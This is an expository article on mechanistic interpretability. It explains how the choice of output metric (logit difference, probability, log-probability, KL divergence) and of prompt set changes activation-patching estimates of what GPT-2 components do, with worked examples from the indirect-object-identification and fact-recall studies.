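# How the output metric and the prompt set change estimates of what a model component does

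## What a component effect estimate measures

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Work on language models often starts by locating the components that matter for some behaviour. A component is a part of the model whose activation (its numerical output on a given input) can be changed separately from the rest, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, an edge between two parts, or a learned feature. The component effect is how much the model's output changes when a researcher overwrites that activation. Its size depends on how the researcher scores the output and which prompts they use, so two researchers studying the same head can get different numbers without either making a mistake.

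### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model behind many of the results in this field, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

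The model converts tokens to logits through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, move information between positions. At each position, a head gives weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to them), reads mostly from those with high weight, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a non-linear transformation to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and projects it to logits.

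### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another prompt. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one word, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and its right answer is "John". The metric on both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

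*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the first, the model reads the clean prompt and the researcher saves the activation of the chosen component, say head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). In the second, the model reads the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the metric. The third run repeats the second up to layer 9, where the researcher replaces the output of head 9.9 with the saved clean version. The later layers then compute as usual on the altered stream, and the researcher records the metric again. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising.

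Suppose the metric is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and −1.5 in the patched run. The head's effect is then −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5. The total effect, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is 6, so patching this head recovers a quarter of it. Zhang and Nanda always divide the logit-difference effect by the total effect in this way, which typically puts the result between 0 and 1.

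The comparison leaves out anything the two prompts have in common. The prompts match up to the changed word in the second clause, and GPT-2 attends only backwards, so every activation before that word is the same in both runs and patching it has no effect. Parts of the model that detect English text or predict that a name comes next should also behave much alike on both prompts, which Nanda considers the main purpose of the design. The experiment therefore gives no information about how the model recognises English or expects a name.

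In noising, the model instead runs on the clean prompt, and the researcher overwrites the head's output with the version saved from the corrupted run. If the metric falls from 3 to 2, the effect is −1. At least with a metric that rises as performance improves, a component that supports the right answer therefore gets a positive effect under denoising and a negative one under noising.

Both cases fit one definition. Let $x$ be the prompt of the run that receives the patch, $x'$ the prompt that supplies the activation, $a_c(x')$ the activation of component $c$ on $x'$, $M$ the model's output and $m$ the metric. The effect for one prompt pair is the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the unpatched run:

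$$e_m(c;\,x,x') \;=\; m\big(M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x'))\big)\;-\;m\big(M(x)\big)$$

In denoising, $x$ is corrupted and $x'$ is clean, and noising swaps them. Sign conventions vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the patched run from the unpatched one. Zhang and Nanda reverse their usual order of subtraction for KL divergence (a measure of how far the output distribution lies from the clean one), because a lower value means better recovery.

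### Why the two directions disagree

Denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which corrupts an activation in a clean run, tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the output needs both of two components, A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact.

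Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for the gap in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. If both effects are counted as positive when the component helps, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the invented example, the noising drop was 1 and the denoising gain was 1.5, so the interaction is −0.5. If the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction is +1 for the circuit that needs both components and −1 for the circuit that needs either one.

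In real models, the interaction term can be large enough to change the ranking of components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each kind of effect on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and at 0.509 when it used three random names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15. The researchers also prove that the interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations move closer together, which fits these results.

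Researchers disagree about which direction to prefer. Nanda considers showing that a component is sufficient much stronger evidence than showing that it matters, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring component importance. An effect is hard to interpret if its direction isn't reported.

### Where the idea comes from

The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the epidemiologist James Robins and others developed before it was applied to language models. The method splits a treatment's effect into parts that act through different routes. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. To isolate it, one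 would withhold the drug and set the patient's aspirin intake to what it would have been with the drug.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin had in the earlier example. On the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and recorded the proportional change in the ratio. They then averaged this change over many sentences, 2,873 in the main neuron dataset.

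A researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention, and so can compute the effect for a single prompt pair directly. Medical trials compare groups because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a drug at the same time.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. In Pearl's usage, the treatment stays at its baseline and only the mediator changes, which corresponds to denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow another convention, which uses the term for noising and calls the denoising effect the "pure" indirect effect.

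### From one prompt pair to a population

Hardly anyone cares about John, Mary and the bag as such. The claim a researcher wants to make is about a kind of sentence, and for that the relevant quantity is the population effect, the expected value of the per-pair effect over a distribution $D$ of clean and corrupted prompt pairs:

$$E_m(c;\,D) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim D}\big[\,e_m(c;\,x,x')\,\big]$$

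In practice, the researcher draws $n$ pairs from $D$ and reports the average effect over them. The definition of the target includes both $m$ and $D$, so changing either one changes the quantity being measured, not just how it is measured.

A head might have an effect of 2 on sentences that repeat the first-named person ("John and Mary … John") and 0 on sentences that repeat the second ("Mary and John … John"). Its population effect is then 1 over an even mixture of the two kinds and 2 over the first kind alone. A researcher who draws ten pairs from the mixture and happens to get seven of the first kind will report 1.4. The error of 0.4 comes from sampling, and drawing more pairs would tend to reduce it. A researcher who draws only the first kind will report 2, which is correct for that population, and drawing more pairs of that kind will not bring the estimate closer to 1.

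The choice of metric also determines which effect is measured. A head that adds 1 to the logits of both names has zero effect on the logit difference for every pair in the population, but it increases the probability of "Mary". Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, so averaging over a million pairs would make each estimate more precise without removing the difference between them.

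In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for this separation using the standard terms of causal inference. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. They say activation patching supports claims about how an edit affects a chosen metric over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda also say that patching results do not extend beyond the prompt distribution used to obtain them.

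Papers differ in the metric, patched activation and prompt population they use. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 paper on attention heads, scores each head by the change in the probability of the expected token, patches in the head's mean activation over clean runs, and averages over several datasets. Its head effects differ from those in the John and Mary experiment in all three respects, so a mismatch between them would not be evidence that either is wrong.

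If a paper doesn't say what population its prompts represent, and a second set of prompts gives a different estimate, readers can't tell whether the first estimate was off by chance or the two sets measure effects on different populations. For example, two hundred sentences from one template (a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or objects) can be a decent sample of that template but are a very poor sample of English sentences with an indirect object.

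### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt pair, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces those runs with a linear approximation. For denoising, one clean run and one corrupted run supply the two activations, and one backward pass through the corrupted run supplies the gradient of the metric, that is, how fast the metric changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations multiplied by that gradient:

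$$e_m(c) \;\approx\; \big(a_c(\text{clean})-a_c(\text{corrupted})\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

These three passes cover every component at once. Nanda estimates a speed-up of roughly 30,000 times for patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

A linear approximation works best for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it matched exact patching well for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. This approximation error is separate from sampling error, and averaging over more prompts may not remove it. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates, which can then be checked with exact patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

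### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about John and Mary is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has become the field's standard test case. In IOI, a sentence introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off before naming the recipient. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from templates and traced how GPT-2 small completes them. Over 100,000 examples, the model ranked the recipient's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names and a mean probability of 49% on the recipient's. They attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

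In the clean prompt, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads add the same signal. Elsewhere these heads continue repeated text (having seen A followed by B, they predict B after the next A), but here they attend to the word just after the first "John", relying on previous-token heads that have marked it. At the last word of the prompt, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to direct the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

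Two further classes of head complicate any ranking by effect. Negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the scores of those names, including the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model is wrong by making its predictions less confident. Backup name movers normally do little copying but take over when the regular name movers fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, so a small measured effect does not show that a component does little in normal operation.

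The class names describe what these heads do on IOI sentences, and Nanda warns that the same heads could behave quite differently on other text. A component can carry several unrelated features in overlapping form, which researchers call superposition. Any one prompt activates only a few of those features, so the component's effect depends on which ones the prompts activate. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads perform at least two different tasks. Removing one of these, head 10.2, hurt predictions more than removing any other head in its layer, both on copied digits and on the base64 strings that end some web addresses.

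## How logit difference, probability and KL divergence score the same change

A patch can move every one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 logits, and the metric reduces all those movements to one number. To see what the metric contributes, it helps to hold the logit changes fixed and vary only the scoring. Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ before the patch, $\delta_i$ the amount the patch adds to it, and $p_i$ the token's probability before the patch:

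$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The subscripts $r$ and $w$ stand for the right and the wrong answer, "Mary" and "John" in the running example.

### Logit difference

The logit difference is $z_r - z_w$, so a patch changes it by $\delta_r - \delta_w$. That expression doesn't include the starting logits or any other token's logit. The log of the softmax is $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the last term is the same for every token, so the logit difference is also the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, which is the log odds of "Mary" against "John".

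Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. On the John and Mary prompt, this raises the logit difference by 1, whether the model strongly favors the correct name or favors neither. They think logits are a natural unit for transformers because each component adds its output to a running sum.

Boosting both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference. Constant offsets don't affect the measured effect of a patch either, because they are present with and without it. For example, Nanda found that a fixed term in GPT-2 small's final normalisation favours "John" by about 1 logit, against a total logit difference of about 3.

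The logit difference is also close to linear in the final residual stream. Each token has an output vector $u_i$, and its logit is the dot product of $u_i$ with the normalised stream, plus a constant. If a component adds a vector $v$ (with its mean subtracted) to a stream whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta(z_r - z_w) \;\approx\; \frac{(u_r - u_w)\cdot v}{\sigma}$$

The relation is only approximate because adding $v$ also changes $\sigma$. For instance, doubling the whole stream also doubles $\sigma$, so the logits don't change. Nanda shows that for small changes, the part of $v$ parallel to the existing stream has no effect, and the perpendicular part passes through as if $\sigma$ were constant. Two unrelated vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the approximation is good for a single head but poor for a patch that replaces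 most of the stream.

This linearity covers only the last step. A head in layer 5 also changes what layers 6 to 11 do, and those layers aren't linear. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates a component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. It takes the final residual stream of the corrupted run just before normalisation, subtracts the component's corrupted output and adds its clean output. The resulting change in the logits is the direct effect, and the rest of the patching effect comes through later layers.

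### Probability and log-probability

The slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial p_r}{\partial z_r} = p_r(1-p_r)$$

It peaks at 0.25 when $p_r$ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when $p_r$ is 0.01 or 0.99. For a change too large for the slope to describe, the exact rule is that adding $a$ to the correct logit alone multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^a$. The new probability is then

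$$p' = \frac{p\,e^a}{1-p+p\,e^a}$$

Adding 2 to the correct logit moves the probability from 0.01 to 0.069, from 0.50 to 0.881, or from 0.99 to 0.9986. The table gives the size of this change under four metrics. The last column is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, taken as the clean one.

| Starting probability | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
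| 0.01 | 2 | 0.059 | 1.94 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.381 | 0.57 | 0.434 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 logits can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The constant offset towards "John" therefore affects the change in probability too. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible tokens, adding 2 to the logit for "Mary" would raise its probability by 0.381 if the two logits started equal, and by 0.462 if "Mary" started 1 logit behind.

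Probability also rises very little when a patch partly restores an answer that started with a low probability. Suppose the correct answer has a log-probability of −8 in the corrupted run and −0.1 in the clean run. A patch that closes half of this gap raises the log-probability to −4.05, which raises the probability from 0.0003 to 0.017. The probability in the clean run is 0.90, so the patch closes only about 2% of the gap in probability. Nanda recommends against using probability for this reason. Models spread their computation over many components, and he thinks a single patch is unlikely to recover much more than half of the log-probability gap.

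Log-probability has slope $1-p_r$ with respect to the correct logit, so it rises almost one-for-one with the logit while the answer is unlikely and flattens once the answer becomes the model's top guess. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation and plot it for GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, and after that layer the log-probability hardly changes.

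Both metrics also respond to logits other than the correct one. The log-probability of the right answer changes at a rate of $-p_j$ per unit added to the logit of another token $j$, so a component can raise it by lowering the logit of a likely wrong token. Heimersheim and Nanda call this inhibition and note that it may involve a different mechanism from boosting the answer, which is a reason to track the two separately.

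Probability and KL divergence also barely distinguish a component that raises "Mary" from one that raises names in general. On a prompt with GPT-2 small's average figures for this task, "Mary" has a probability of 49% and the logit difference is 3.56, which puts "John" at about 1.4%. Adding 1 to the logit for "Mary" alone raises its probability to 72%, and adding 1 to the logits for both names raises it to 71%. The logit difference increases by 1 in the first case and stays the same in the second.

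The raw logit of the correct answer avoids saturation but has no fixed zero point, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda find that it often tracks log-probability in practice. It also gives a high score to components that raise many logits at once, though centring the logits on a mean of zero reduces this problem.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose head A adds 2 to the correct logit where the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.99, and head B adds 1 where the probability is 0.50. A has the larger effect on logit difference (2 vs. 1), but B has the larger effect on probability (0.231 vs. 0.009) and log-probability (0.380 vs. 0.009).

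This kind of reversal requires two different baselines. Within one prompt pair, every patch starts from the same unpatched run, so if each patch moves only the correct logit, a larger boost always means a larger rise in probability. Averaging over prompts can change the order. For example, half the prompts might be easy ($p = 0.99$) and half hard ($p = 0.50$), with A active only on the easy ones and B only on the hard ones. If their average effects are 1 and 0.5 in logit difference, they are 0.004 and 0.116 in probability. Averaging probability changes gives most of the weight to prompts on which the model was undecided.

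That weighting is appropriate when the question is which head changes what the model is likely to write. B matters far more in that case, because the model was going to give the right answer on A's prompts anyway. The weighting is less useful for finding which heads compute the answer, because A's low score mostly reflects what the rest of the model had already contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

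Accuracy and rank lose even more information. If "Mary" trails "John" by 0.5 logits, a head that adds 0.4 doesn't change accuracy, while heads that add 0.6 and 6 raise it by the same amount. In the Eiffel Tower example, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes the last competitors, and stays flat elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using such metrics to find components, but accept them for confirming a finished circuit, when the question may be whether the model gets the answer right.

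### When damage looks like recovery

The characteristic error of logit difference is to count damage to the model as restoration. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, and a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference rises from −3 to 0, which is half the total effect of 6, so the patch scores as 50% restoration even though it restored no information about Mary.

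The correct answer's probability can reveal this. In the table, the corrupted run gives "John" a probability of 0.60 and "Mary" 0.03, with 0.37 on everything else. Three different patches bring the logit difference to 0.

| Patch | Logit difference | Share restored | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0% | 0.03 |
| Adds 3 to "Mary" | 0 | 50% | 0.38 |
| Subtracts 3 from "John" | 0 | 50% | 0.07 |
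| Makes all 50,000 tokens equal | 0 | 50% | 0.00002 |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the answers' individual logits or log-probabilities for this reason. They list log-probability and probability as free of the false positive, but an example in Nanda's earlier post shows an exception for log-probability. In the example, a corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit of 100 and every other token 0, and a patch lowers the logit for "Rome" to 0. The log-probability of the right answer, "Paris", rises from −100 to about −10.8, although its logit hasn't changed. When a patch flattens the output, log-probability avoids the false positive only if the right answer started out more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" would stay at 0 in this example, and Nanda suggests that a comparison of this kind might be the most principled.

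Nanda describes a case that may involve the same confusion. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the corrupted prompt names the Colosseum instead. Patching at either of two neighbouring positions strongly affects the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". He speculates that the model looks up the Colosseum at the earlier position and the Eiffel Tower at the later one. If so, a clean patch at either position would raise the metric, but the later patch would do so by bringing in facts about the Eiffel Tower, and the earlier one only by disrupting the recall of "Rome".

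The false positive occurs only if the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. If the two names have equal logits in that run, flattening the output leaves the logit difference at 0, so the score does not improve.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, so it needs no choice of right and wrong answer. With $q$ for the clean distribution and $p$ for the distribution under test,

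$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_i q_i\log q_i \;-\; \sum_i q_i z_i \;+\; \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second form follows from substituting the softmax for $p$. Differentiating it with respect to one logit gives $-q_i$ from the middle term and $p_i$ from the last, so

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

The gradient is the current distribution minus the clean one. In noising, the patch starts from the clean run, where $p = q$ and both the divergence and its gradient are zero. The leading term is then quadratic:

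$$D \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i q_i\delta_i^2 - \big(\sum_i q_i\delta_i\big)^2\Big)$$

For small logit changes, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves KL divergence at zero, and changing the logit of a token that the clean model almost never predicts raises it very little.

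Like a variance, KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. From an even split between two tokens, adding 1 to one of the logits gives a divergence of 0.120 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and so does subtracting 1. The quadratic formula gives 0.125 for both. Away from an even split, the two divergences differ but are still positive. If a token has a clean probability of 0.9, raising its logit by 1 gives 0.035 nats and lowering it by 1 gives 0.059. A noising score in KL divergence can therefore show that a head matters without showing whether it helps, so a name mover and a negative name mover can get the same score.

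That property can be useful in work on whole circuits, where leaving out the negative components can make a circuit appear to recover all of the model's performance or more. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. The paper on ACDC, an automated circuit-finding algorithm, proposed KL divergence as a remedy because any departure from the clean output counts against the circuit, in either direction. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that the metric also picks up variation irrelevant to the question being studied. In the example with 49% on "Mary", adding 1 to that name's logit alone gives 0.12 nats, and adding 1 to both names' logits also gives 0.12.

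In denoising, the patch starts from the corrupted run, and Zhang and Nanda define the effect as a difference of two divergences:

$$D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}})$$

The KL effect is positive when the patch moves the output closer to the clean distribution and negative when it moves the output further away. A patch can therefore raise the probability of the right answer and still have a negative KL effect. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the logit difference is 1 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. By logit difference, the patch restores three times the total effect. But it overshoots the clean value, so the divergence from the clean run rises from 0.111 to 0.273, and the KL effect is −0.162.

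KL divergence can also become infinite if the tested distribution gives a token a probability of exactly zero and the clean one does not. In theory, softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer rounds small enough probabilities to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had this problem with Pythia-160M, a small open model, at both 32-bit and 64-bit precision. They reported only logit and probability differences in their main results and said that their KL experiments led to no qualitatively different conclusions. Computing $\log p_i$ as $z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, without forming the probability first, avoids taking the logarithm of a rounded zero.

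### The zero gradient in attribution patching

The vanishing gradient of KL divergence at the clean run is a serious problem for attribution patching, which multiplies a component's activation change by the gradient of the metric. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any activation is the derivative of the logits with respect to that activation, applied to the vector $p - q$, which is zero at the clean run. First-order attribution patching from that point therefore gives every component a score of exactly zero, however large its true effect.

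Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, note this problem for edge attribution patching: the gradient of KL divergence is zero at the clean run. They use task-specific metrics, such as logit difference, instead. Patching in the denoising direction would also avoid the problem, because it takes the gradient at the corrupted run, where the difference between the two output distributions, $p - q$, is not zero unless both prompts give the same output.

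Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, keep both the noising direction and KL divergence, but take the gradient at several points. They blend the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend, average the gradients, and multiply the average by the activation difference. With $x'$ and $x$ for the corrupted and clean embeddings, and $L$ for the metric, an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ gets the score

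$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

The method adapts integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a prediction to input tokens. Step $k = m$ uses the clean prompt, where the KL gradient is still zero, but the other steps contribute. Hanna and colleagues use five steps.

In the example of an even split between two tokens, suppose blending moves the logit in equal steps from its clean value to a value 1 higher. The KL gradients at the five steps are then 0.190, 0.146, 0.099, 0.050 and 0. Their average, 0.097, is much closer to the true divergence of 0.120 than the first-order estimate of 0 is. More steps would close the gap in this toy case, but they would not make the method exact in a real model, because it combines gradients taken on blended prompts with an activation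 difference taken between the unblended ones.

Researchers choose very different numbers of steps. Wu and colleagues used 200 on GPT-2 and Pythia models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used seven, and its metric was the KL divergence between a model with an adapter (a set of added weights) at full strength and the same model with the adapter scaled down. The paper also tested how the number of steps affected the difference in attribution similarity it was measuring. The difference was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with seven, and both 95% intervals lay well above zero. With one step it was 0.06, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.13, which would have led to a different conclusion than the four-step result.

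Versions of this method differ in how much compute they need. One blends the activations instead of the input embeddings, and Hanna and colleagues say that it performs similarly but needs more compute as the model gets deeper. *SAGE* (2024) starts from that formula but adopts a "clean-corrupt" variant that needs less compute, citing evidence that it does about as well. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the combination of blended inputs and KL divergence EAP-IG-KL. It argues that because researchers often judge a finished circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, it makes sense to score the edges by the same quantity.

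Small gradients are a problem for log-probability as well as KL divergence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores components by the log-probability of the correct answer and warns that first-order scores are unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero. This happens whenever the model is confident, because the log-probability saturates. If the answer has a probability of 0.99 and noising a head lowers the answer's logit by 6, the log-probability falls by 1.61. The slope at the clean run is only 0.01, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.06. Logit difference is linear in the logits, so the first-order estimate would be exact for this last step, from logits to metric.

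Logit difference is linear in the logits, so it avoids the curvature of the final softmax, but first-order scores can still be wrong because of curvature between the component and the logits. Syed and colleagues compared first-order scores with exact patching in a small model completing Python documentation, using logit difference as the metric. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the first-order scores tended to overstate effects by a factor of about two.

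*When Attribution Patching Lies* divides the total error into a quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. One extra gradient-like computation, a Hessian-vector product, gives the quadratic term. For KL divergence at the clean run, this term is the largest part of the effect. In the two-token example, it gives 0.125 where the gradient gives 0. One can also measure something nearer the component, such as how strongly a name mover attends to "Mary". Nanda expects the linear approximation to be more accurate over this shorter distance, though it then estimates an effect on the head and not on the model's answer.

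### Answers that are sets of tokens

Many tasks have more than one right answer. Any plural verb can follow "The keys on the cabinet", and any singular verb is wrong. GPT-2 should continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number from 42 to 99. For both tasks, Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of the wrong answers from the total probability of the right ones. Wu and colleagues describe the same metric for verbs and a version that sums logits, but in their experiments they use logit difference only where the right and wrong answers are each a single token.

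Summing logits and summing probabilities can score the same change very differently. Suppose "are" has a probability of 0.3 and ten rare plural verbs have 0.0001 each. One patch adds 1 to the logit of "are", and another adds 1 to the logit of each rare verb. The first patch raises the summed logit by 1 and the summed probability by 0.24. The second raises the summed logit by 10 and the summed probability by 0.001. A sum of logits counts every verb equally, including verbs the model would almost never write, while a sum of probabilities depends mostly on the few likely ones.

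Summed logits have a further problem when the sets differ in size. The example with the year 1741 has 58 right endings and 42 wrong ones. Adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary doesn't change the model's output probabilities, but it raises the summed difference by 16. Averaging within each set instead of summing fixes this, though rare tokens still count as much as common ones.

A difference of summed probabilities has the weaknesses of probability. Raising the logits of the right and wrong answers equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, but can still change the probability difference. If plural verbs have a total probability of 0.4 and singular verbs 0.1, adding 1 to the logits of all of them raises the difference from 0.30 to 0.44. A component that only makes verbs more likely would therefore appear to help with agreement.

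Nanda suggests comparing a logit with either the average or the "logsumexp" of a basket of similar tokens, such as the capitals of European countries when the answer is "Paris". Logsumexp means exponentiating the logits, adding them up and taking the logarithm. Applied to the right set $C$ and the wrong set $W$, it gives

$$\log\sum_{i\in C} e^{z_i} - \log\sum_{i\in W} e^{z_i} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(W)}$$

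This is the log odds of one set against the other. It equals the ordinary logit difference when each set has one member, and boosting all verbs equally does not change it. It also depends mostly on the likely tokens in each set. With "are" and the ten rare verbs as the right set, the two patches score 0.998 and 0.006.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* uses multiple-choice questions and measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options, because some components help by lowering the logits of the wrong options. Subtracting the mean change gives a score of 0.75 both to a patch that adds 1 to the correct option's logit and to a patch that subtracts 1 from each of the other three. Using only the correct option's raw logit, the first patch would score 1 and the second 0.

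When an answer has several tokens, Nanda suggests averaging their log-probabilities, but the later tokens can be misleading. GPT-2 splits "Neel" into "Ne" and "el", and a model can predict "el" after "Ne" even if it could not predict the name from the prompt alone.

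## When changing the metric changes which components are found

The disagreements above were derived by arithmetic, and they would matter little if they were rare in real components. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching the same activations on the same prompts and scoring the output with more than one metric. They covered five tasks and always patched clean activations into the corrupted run.

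### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-style models look up a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. To test how the metric affects where this lookup appears to happen, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with equal length and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL's logit for the right answer is on average 6.85 higher than its logit for the other prompt's answer. Because the two prompts swap roles, the same difference averages −6.85 in the corrupted run, so the average total effect, which is the clean value minus the corrupted one, is 13.7.

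The researchers patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position, and summed the effects over layers. The table gives the sum at the last subject token divided by the sum at the middle subject tokens. Gaussian noise corrupts the prompt by adding random numbers to the subject's embeddings instead of naming another subject.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
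|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has a larger effect than the middle tokens under both corruptions when the metric is probability. When the metric is logit difference, its effect is only slightly larger under token replacement, and the middle tokens have the larger effect under noise. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, so changing the metric in their setting changes which position looks more important. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

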